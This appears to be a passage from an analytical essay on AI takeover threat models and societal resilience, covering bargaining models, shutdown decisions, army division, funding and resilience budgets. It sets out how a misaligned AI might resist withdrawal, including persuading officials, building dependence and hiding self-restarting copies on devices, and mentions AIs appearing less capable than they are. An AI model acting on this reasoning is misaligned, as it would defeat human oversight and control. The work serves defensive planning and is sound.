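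Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which makes attacking look much better than it is. If a failed attempt ended in shutdown, the same AI would need a success chance above about 51% (50.25 ÷ 99), even if the attempt had no other downside. So a small risk of shutdown can give an AI a motive to attack, but not if the attack is hopeless.

The same effect appears in the simpler model. If an AI has a position worth 80 but sees a 50% chance that people will take it all away, the position's expected value is only 40, and the chance of success the AI needs falls from 87% to 60%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes the resulting danger as a security dilemma, in which humans and AI might each have reason to strike first even if both would prefer to cooperate.

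Goldstein adds that a side losing power has reason to fight before it gets weaker. He gives the example of Israel, which bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. He mostly expects humans to be the side in decline, since AI keeps improving. But a particular AI could also be in decline if its developers were about to replace it or its users would soon be able to do without it. Even a deal to give humans an off switch would be hard to reach, because the deal itself would shift power from the AI to humans.

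Making withdrawal easier while leaving people open to attack would therefore be risky. Filters and secure software lower the AI's chance of winning, so they ought to be in place by the time anyone seriously threatens to switch it off.

### When people would withdraw

People face a decision of their own. Let *q* be how likely they think it is that the AI is misaligned, *D* the damage they expect from leaving a misaligned AI in place, and *C* the cost of withdrawing it. They withdraw if:

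*qD* > *C*, or *q* > *C* ÷ *D*

If *D* is 100 and *C* is 30, people will give up the AI only if they think there is more than a 30% chance that it is misaligned. If *C* is 10, anything above 10% is enough. Anthropic's customers lost very little when the American government had two models withdrawn in June 2026, so a modest worry could justify the withdrawal. If *C* were above 100, people would keep the AI even if they were certain it was misaligned.

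An AI can protect itself by lowering *q* through persuasion or raising *C* through dependence. Suppose officials would put *q* at 40% based on the evidence, but the AI persuades them that it is 20%. If *C* is 30, they would then keep the AI, but if *C* is 10, they would still withdraw it. Backup food, medicine and power would lower *C*, so the AI would have to be more persuasive to avoid withdrawal. *C* also includes the harm the AI might do if it fought back, so biological defences lower it too.

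Making withdrawal less disruptive would also lead to more false alarms. If officials withdrew an AI whenever they believed the chance that it was harmful was just over 10%, and their beliefs were accurate, almost nine in ten of the AIs withdrawn at that level would be harmless. The calculation already includes the harm from those mistakes, but a minister might still struggle to explain to voters why a harmless AI was switched off.

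### Keeping recovery possible and surviving a shutdown

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Ross Gruetzemacher distinguishes two purposes of resilience: to keep it possible to regain control of an AI, and to make sure people can survive what they have to do to regain it.

To keep recovery possible, Gruetzemacher would give physical systems limits that even a superintelligence couldn't get around. For example, robots could stop working unless equipment under human control regularly renewed their permission to run. Power stations could have physical off switches that no hacker could bypass, and restarting a station could require two people on site. An AI might still persuade those two people. Gruetzemacher accepts that, because his aim is to leave an AI with only methods that might fail.

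Authorities might contain a small incident by isolating one data centre. For a worse one they might have to disrupt networks, or in the worst case shut off the power. Shutting off the power could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, so Gruetzemacher would reserve it for when humanity was about to lose control permanently. To help people survive a shutdown, he would prioritise food supplies, medicines and backup power. Researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but he writes that no state has acted on their findings.

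The supplies might have to last a long time. A misaligned AI could hide copies of itself on people's phones and computers, with a program that follows the news and restarts the copies when the restrictions lift. Gruetzemacher therefore wants authorities to remove the threat before they restore normal service. A hospital with three days of fuel might survive the shutdown but run out while authorities search for the copies.

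Physical resilience does help against economic capture through these preparations. Suppose that, in the model above, withdrawing an AI that runs most of a country's factories would do 30 units of harm, perhaps 20 from people going without food, medicine and power, and 10 from lost production. Stockpiles and generators can't replace the lost production, but if they prevented the other 20 units of harm, the belief needed for withdrawal would fall from 30% to 10%. That would make it easier for people to take the economy back, although the critics are right that an air filter can't stop an AI from running most of it.

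Gruetzemacher also expects preparation to deter an AI. Good supplies make the threat of a shutdown believable, which raises *L*, the amount the AI stands to lose. If *L* rose from 50 to 100, an AI with a position worth 20 would need a 60% chance of success instead of 47%.

This works only if the AI thinks peaceful behaviour will keep it running. If it expects a shutdown anyway, the same supplies make its present position less valuable and an attack more tempting. A government could promise to let the AI keep some of what it wanted if it withdrew peacefully, but the AI would have to believe the promise.

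Gruetzemacher limits these benefits to AIs that deliberately resist control. He thinks automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast, suit accidental loss of control better because nobody has to authorise them in a crisis. But he counts gradual dependence as accidental, and it is hard to see what would trip a circuit breaker while people lost their skills over 15 years. Somebody would have to decide to stop relying on AI, and backup supplies would make that decision easier whether or not any AI was resisting.

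### Who commands the army

None of this would defeat an AI that already commanded the largest armies and industries, which was Kokotajlo's point about France and its secure power grid. In the model, the grid makes withdrawal less harmful to the French, but the AI's chance of winning stays close to 100%.

Finnveden thought Buterin already had an answer in his condition that local authorities run physical security. Under that condition, no single AI would control all the armed forces, even within the United States. Finnveden doubted that police forces run by other AIs could match a national army. But he found it plausible that the government would buy military AI from several companies, so that different units ran on different systems, and suggested that people could push for this. Kokotajlo doubts that the government would buy from several companies.

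Dividing the army has an awkward side effect. Suppose each AI has a 30% chance of being misaligned, independently of the others. If one AI runs the whole army, there is a 30% chance that all of it is misaligned. If three AIs run a third each, the chance that all three are misaligned is:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%

But the chance that at least one is misaligned is:

1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 66%

Dividing control of the army among three AIs makes a revolt by the whole army much less likely but a revolt by part of it more likely. This is probably worthwhile if the other two thirds could defeat the rebels. It is much less so if the three AIs have similar training, because they might then all have the same fault.

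Division also fails if the AIs join forces, which Finnveden expects to become extremely hard to prevent as AIs get further beyond human ability. Carlsmith thinks anyone who predicts such an alliance has to explain, among other things, why the AIs could coordinate and why each would prefer sharing power with other AIs to a deal with humans. He also describes the danger that AIs could separately stop taking orders without forming an alliance, which would leave people who relied on one AI to stop another with no help from either.

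Buterin's view of the military gives little reason to expect his condition to hold. He considers actors close to the military the main source of risk, and expects them to push hard for exemptions from any treaty that slows AI. He also thinks many ways of keeping a leading AI aligned would work less well once it was closely tied to military uses.

Ajeya Cotra describes a later stage when every country depends entirely on an automated military. She thinks AI systems could then easily take over if they wanted to. Keeping human soldiers in important roles would delay that stage, but a country that did so might fear losing to one that didn't.

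### When people have nothing left to withhold

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) argues that an AI could leave people worse off than if AI had never existed, even if it never used its army. When two sides bargain, neither will accept less than it would get if the talks failed. But if talks with a powerful AI failed, humans could end up with less than they had before AI existed, since the AI could fight them or outbid them for land and energy. They might therefore peacefully accept a deal that left them worse off.

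In Mohseni's model, people have leverage over an AI if it needs what they supply, such as labour, or if they can inflict losses on it. An AI that doesn't care about people will leave them better off than before only if the two kinds of leverage together are large enough. For example, people might need 10% of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI. If the AI would lose 15% of its output without their cooperation and another 5% in a conflict, their leverage is 20%, and a deal that leaves them better off is possible. If better robots cut those losses to 3% and 2%, people's leverage is only 5%, which is too little for such a deal.

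Mohseni assumes that both kinds of leverage shrink as AI improves. This is plausible for the damage people can do, because damage equal to a tenth of an AI's output today would equal only a hundredth once the AI produced ten times as much. It is less certain that the AI will need people less, because new tasks for them might keep appearing. Mohseni compares people to American horses and mules, most of which disappeared once tractors and motor vehicles could do their work.

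Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* discusses when AI would become what Cotra calls self-sufficient, with enough factories, mines and robots to maintain itself and keep growing without human work. A strike by workers would then no longer hurt it. Backup food and power would still keep people alive during a shutdown, but this would help only if people could still shut the AI down.

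A self-sufficient AI might leave people alone if it wanted nothing they had. Mohseni accepts this, but expects an AI with unlimited goals to want their land and energy. Either way, the AI would decide what happened to people, because they couldn't seriously harm or hinder it. In this sense, a takeover without attack depends on force, even if nobody uses it.

Mohseni advises people to preserve their ability to penalize AI, and to bind it to future terms while they can still halt its development. A promise from an AI that is gaining power means little if nobody can enforce it later. Mohseni also warns against halting development based on capability alone, because that would give every capable AI, even an aligned one, a reason to appear less capable than it is.

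## Whether an emphasis on resilience misdirects preparedness

Preserving people's leverage over AI while they still have it would take money and attention, and much of funders' resilience spending goes to preparing for attacks. Critics fear that this leaves too little for preventing a takeover that involves no attack. Supporters answer that attacks are worth preparing for whether or not an AI ever tries to take over.

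### Which measures cover which threats

The table compares seven threats with five kinds of resilience. Biological resilience means filters, tests and vaccines. Cyber resilience means secure software, and supply resilience means stockpiles and backup power. Information resilience includes varied media and loyal AI analysts. Institutional resilience includes staff who can work without AI, a choice of suppliers and independent checks.

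A measure is marked "direct" if it acts on the main way a threat does harm, and "indirect" if it blocks a secondary way or makes another response, such as withdrawing the AI, easier. The marks are judgements about what each measure could do if it worked.

| Threat | Biological | Cyber | Supply | Information | Institutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human misuse | Direct: limits an outbreak | Direct: leaves fewer flaws to exploit | Direct: covers an outage | Direct: exposes scams and fakes | Indirect: speeds up the response |
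| Accident | None: few accidents involve a pathogen | Direct: contains a faulty AI | Direct: covers an outage | Indirect: prompts people to check AI's answers | Direct: lets staff take over the work |
| AI takeover by force | Direct: saves lives in an attack | Direct: makes weapons and power grids harder to seize | Direct: helps people survive an attack or a shutdown | Indirect: helps people believe warnings | Direct: keeps any one AI from commanding the whole army |
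| Persuasion | Indirect: makes it safer to act on doubts | Indirect: protects rival advisers from hacking | Indirect: makes it cheaper to act on doubts | Direct: flags manipulation | Direct: keeps someone in the room who doesn't use the AI |
| Economic capture | Indirect: makes withdrawal safer | Indirect: prevents theft but not honest profit | Indirect: makes withdrawal cheaper | Indirect: helps owners compare advice | Direct: keeps other suppliers available |
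| Institutional capture | Indirect: makes withdrawal safer | Indirect: stops an AI from secretly altering files | Indirect: makes withdrawal cheaper | Indirect: tells officials what the AI left out | Direct: keeps staff able to decide |
| Gradual disempowerment | None: there is no attacker | None: may even speed up delegation | Indirect: makes it cheaper to stop using AI | Indirect: helps people notice what they are losing | Direct: preserves human skills and authority |

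Biological, cyber and supply measures act directly on misuse, accidents and force in eight of nine cases. They never act directly on the other four threats, so the critics are right about the gap. But in most of those cases they act indirectly, which gives some protection, especially if people try to withdraw an AI.

A weakness in one kind of resilience can also undermine another. Bengio and colleagues give the example of Hurricane Sandy in New York in 2012. The airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights stayed delayed because road and rail problems kept airline staff from getting to work. Similarly, a city might have excellent filters but nobody left who could run them without an AI.

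### Where the money goes

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has an AI resilience programme run by Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI. Zaremba explains in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the programme starts with four areas: engineered pandemics, the security of critical computer systems, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. The Foundation chose them because they combine large, near-term risks with a chance to have an immediate impact. It handles AI's economic effects in a separate programme because it expects the economic transition to be very large.

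Some of this would help with the coverage problem that limits Buterin's defences. The biological work includes indoor air cleaning, and the cyber work focuses on organisations that can't afford good security. The model safety work covers alignment research and independent testing, so the programme isn't only about surviving attacks. But none of the four areas is about governments or companies handing decisions to AI. The nearest is the research on how AI affects young people's learning and human connection.

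In June 2026 the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that the Foundation had not published a list of them by 1 November, and counts only three publicly named staff working on resilience. Since June the Foundation has also announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026) and $50 million to be shared by 163 non-profits (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). Neither belongs to the resilience programme, though some of the $50 million supports local journalism, which might make it slightly harder for one AI to control what a town hears.

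OpenAI itself has promised more, committing $1 billion in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* to help essential services defend themselves against cyberattacks. That figure includes training, technical support and subsidised access to OpenAI's own models, so it isn't all cash. For biology, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* offers sponsored access to a specialised model, GPT-Rosalind. Developers and governments can use it to screen DNA orders, detect outbreaks early or design vaccines.

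These programmes could protect a lot of people, but they may also increase dependence on AI. A water company that can keep its software secure only with OpenAI's help is safer from criminals but has more to lose if it has to stop using the AI. Funders could reduce this problem by subsidising AI only for organisations that keep a way to manage without it.

The known sums for information and social measures are mostly much smaller. Bengio and colleagues list a $2 million fund from Microsoft and OpenAI for work such as marking AI-generated media and educating the public. They also list up to £4 million from the UK AI Security Institute for projects to safeguard societal systems, and $10 million from Anthropic for research and policy ideas on AI's economic impact. The largest sum is OpenAI's $50 million for purposes such as AI literacy, community innovation and economic opportunity.

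An industry fund run through the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, also focuses on recognisable hazards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes more than $5 million for 11 grantees, after calls for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. But one grant is relevant to takeover because it pays for monitors that would catch AI agents scheming against their users.

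### What the plans include

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a table of resilience measures with rows for biological and chemical attacks, cyberattacks, and fakes and manipulation. A fourth row covers measures that apply to many risks, such as outside audits and insurance. The table has no row for loss of control or for economic or institutional capture, although other chapters discuss loss of control and threats to human autonomy. Outside the table, Bengio and colleagues mention retraining and unemployment insurance for workers displaced by AI.

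They also suggest that AI could strengthen government when officials have more work than they can handle. This would be useful in an emergency, but a department could easily come to rely on an AI it can't later give up. The same measure can therefore improve resilience to attack while increasing the risk of disempowerment.

Brian Jackson, a RAND researcher, covers institutions better in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), though he sets the most extreme scenarios aside. He expects damaging AI accidents to become a normal part of life. He borrows the idea from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that complex and tightly connected systems will sometimes fail in ways their designers couldn't foresee.

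Jackson recommends preparations at five levels. Individuals could keep some money in an account that their AI agent can't reach. Firms could limit how many orders an agent may place in an hour, so that one mistake isn't repeated thousands of times. Infrastructure operators could keep the ability to run their systems manually, even if this is less efficient. State and local governments could find out in advance whether they have the legal authority to cut off a data centre. National governments could share warnings, arrange insurance and support displaced workers.

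Several of these measures would also help against a takeover without attack. If a power company can run its grid manually, it can stop using an AI that is broken, misaligned or too expensive. Citing such ordinary problems seems the most promising way to get institutional resilience adopted, because an official who thinks takeover is science fiction may still worry about an AI agent that deletes payroll records.

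### Narayanan and Kapoor's case

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology", make a detailed case for resilience in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare resilience with nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI away from most people.

Nuclear nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI has no comparable bottleneck. The main techniques are well known, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. Restrictions might therefore delay the spread of a capability by a few months, and keeping them effective for longer would take more and more government control over what people can build and publish. If somebody then found a much cheaper way to train AI, a society that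 had relied on restrictions would have few other defences.

Their main historical example is the internet. Early computer worms did billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds brought down major shopping sites. People responded mostly by making software safer, for instance by paying for bug reports and issuing fixes faster. For years, automated tools have been far better than unaided humans at finding some kinds of bugs. Anyone could download these tools, but they mainly helped defenders, who had better access to the systems being tested.

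A biological attack requires materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so society can screen DNA orders and track dangerous materials without restricting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect any of this to happen automatically, and they warn that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk.

This argument is strong for misuse, the risk it addresses, but weaker for takeover. If a government withdraws one model, a criminal can use another. But if the model itself is misaligned, withdrawing it removes the attacker, unless it has copied itself elsewhere. A restriction that lasts a few months could therefore be much more valuable against a misaligned AI than against a criminal. A bug-finding tool also doesn't try to influence the people who use it, whereas an AI adviser might.

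Supporters of resilience also argue that human misuse is more likely than AI takeover, because it requires only a capable AI and one person who wants to do harm. That person doesn't have to wait for governments to start trusting AI. This argument is plausible for the next few years, but it becomes less certain as AI systems become more capable and gain more authority.

The benefits also don't depend on any view about AI. Jackson points out that better biosecurity would help against natural diseases, and that many preparations after the attacks of 11 September 2001 were useful against threats other than terrorism. Clean air and backup power would be good investments in many places even if AI progress stopped tomorrow. (The same goes for staff who can work without computers.)

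Supporters sometimes add that resilience is politically easier than restricting AI, because AI companies have less reason to oppose a policy that doesn't impose costs on them. But it may be harder to carry out. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that it has been hard to deliver in the United States. Congress has to pass laws and provide money, and many agencies then have to work together. A president can restrict companies with far less cooperation, as the withdrawal of Anthropic's two models in June 2026 showed. Bengio and colleagues write that the benefits of resilience are so widely spread that no single organisation has enough reason to pay for them.

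### Whether attack defences crowd out other work

The simplest argument that an emphasis on resilience misdirects preparedness is that money and attention are limited, so spending on air filters leaves less for other work. Grants from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, are some evidence against this. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million to $65 million over the same period, so biosecurity's share of the combined total only rose from 15% to 16%.

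Both budgets have continued to grow. Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion to the AI work in 2026, and by September it had given more than $150 million for biosecurity. It says staff time limits it more than money does. Funding filters may therefore take no money away from other projects, but it still takes grantmakers' time away from them.

Money could become even less scarce. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projects that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That figure covers all causes and depends on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public. Stan points out the awkward consequence that funding for independent scrutiny of AI companies would depend on how valuable those companies are.

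A subtler criticism is that measurable hazards draw attention away from diffuse ones. Zaremba's criteria could have this effect, because a programme that looks for near-term risks and immediate impact will tend to prioritise a possible pandemic over a loss of human influence that takes 15 years. The rows in the *International AI Safety Report* fit the same pattern, as do Gandhi and colleagues' indicators of how well a country could cope.

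But the pattern has other possible explanations. Funders may have considered institutional capture and decided that pandemics were more urgent, or they may have received few good proposals about it. Coefficient Giving's figures don't show which explanation is right, because they don't separate work on institutions from the rest of its AI spending. Rejected proposals would be better evidence. If funders often turned down strong projects on dependence because the results would be hard to measure, the charge would be much more convincing.

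### Whether resilience excuses faster development

Critics also fear that people will tolerate faster AI development if they think society can survive the results. Jackson comes close to recommending this when he writes that resilience measures "support national racing to increasingly advanced AI capability" because they hedge against its risks. Narayanan and Kapoor cite resilience to argue against strict limits on what AI companies release, though they accept that restrictions might help in the short run.

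OpenAI's behaviour also fits the worry. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reported the pledge alongside the launch of Astra, a model that can sometimes evade human monitoring. But OpenAI had slowed its development only weeks earlier, and the timing doesn't show that the pledge made the launch easier. These examples show people using resilience to argue for speed or against restrictions, but they don't show that any company sped up because of it.

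Jackson's own analysis also contains a reason to race less. He argues that a country that gets advanced AI later could still overtake the leader if it handles AI accidents better, and a government that believed this would be less afraid of coming second. Suppose (with invented amounts) that AI brings the leader benefits worth 100 a year and accidents costing 90, for a net gain of 10. A second country starts two years later but has 5% lower accident costs, the advantage Jackson uses in his illustration. Its accidents cost 85.5 a year, so it gains 14.5 a year, and its total gain passes the leader's about six and a half years after the leader started.

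### What the next dollar should buy

An emphasis on resilience can be right at first and wrong later. Suppose a country faces three separate risks of catastrophe: 4% from human misuse, 2% from AI using force and 4% from a takeover without attack. It spends heavily on physical resilience and secure software, which halve the risks from misuse and force but cut the last one by only 5%. (All of these numbers are invented.)

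| Risk | Before | Reduction | After | Share of total before | Share of total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human misuse | 4% | 50% | 2% | 40% | 29% |
| AI takeover by force | 2% | 50% | 1% | 20% | 15% |
| Takeover without attack | 4% | 5% | 3.8% | 40% | 56% |
| Total | 10% | 32% | 6.8% | 100% | 100% |

The spending reduced the country's total risk by almost a third, so it was well worth it, even though it did very little to reduce the risk of takeover without attack. Takeover without attack now makes up more than half of the remaining risk.

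The country should spend its next dollar on whatever reduces the total risk most. That may not be measures against takeover without attack, because a large risk can be very hard to reduce. Suppose the country has already bought the cheapest filters and fixed the easiest software, so another round of the same spending would cut the remaining risks from misuse and force by only 10%, or 0.3 percentage points. Information and institutional measures would do better if, for the same money, they cut the risk of takeover without attack by more than 8%, since 8% of 3.8 is about 0.3. But if another round of physical defences would halve the risks from misuse and force again, it would remove 1.5 points, and the other measures would have to cut the risk of takeover without attack by about 39% to match it.

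Nobody knows the real percentages, so it makes sense to run small trials before moving large budgets. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's grants of up to £200,000 might pay for a few offices to rehearse a week without AI. Dependence on AI would look less urgent if most of them managed easily, but if they failed, funders would have a measurable problem to work on.

In the same illustration, the "excuse" would cancel out the benefits of resilience if confidence in resilience led to faster development and raised all three remaining risks by 47%, bringing the total back to 10%. That is a large increase, so resilience could encourage some extra speed and still be worth having. But even with the total back at 10%, the country's risk of takeover without attack would have risen from 4% to 5.6%.
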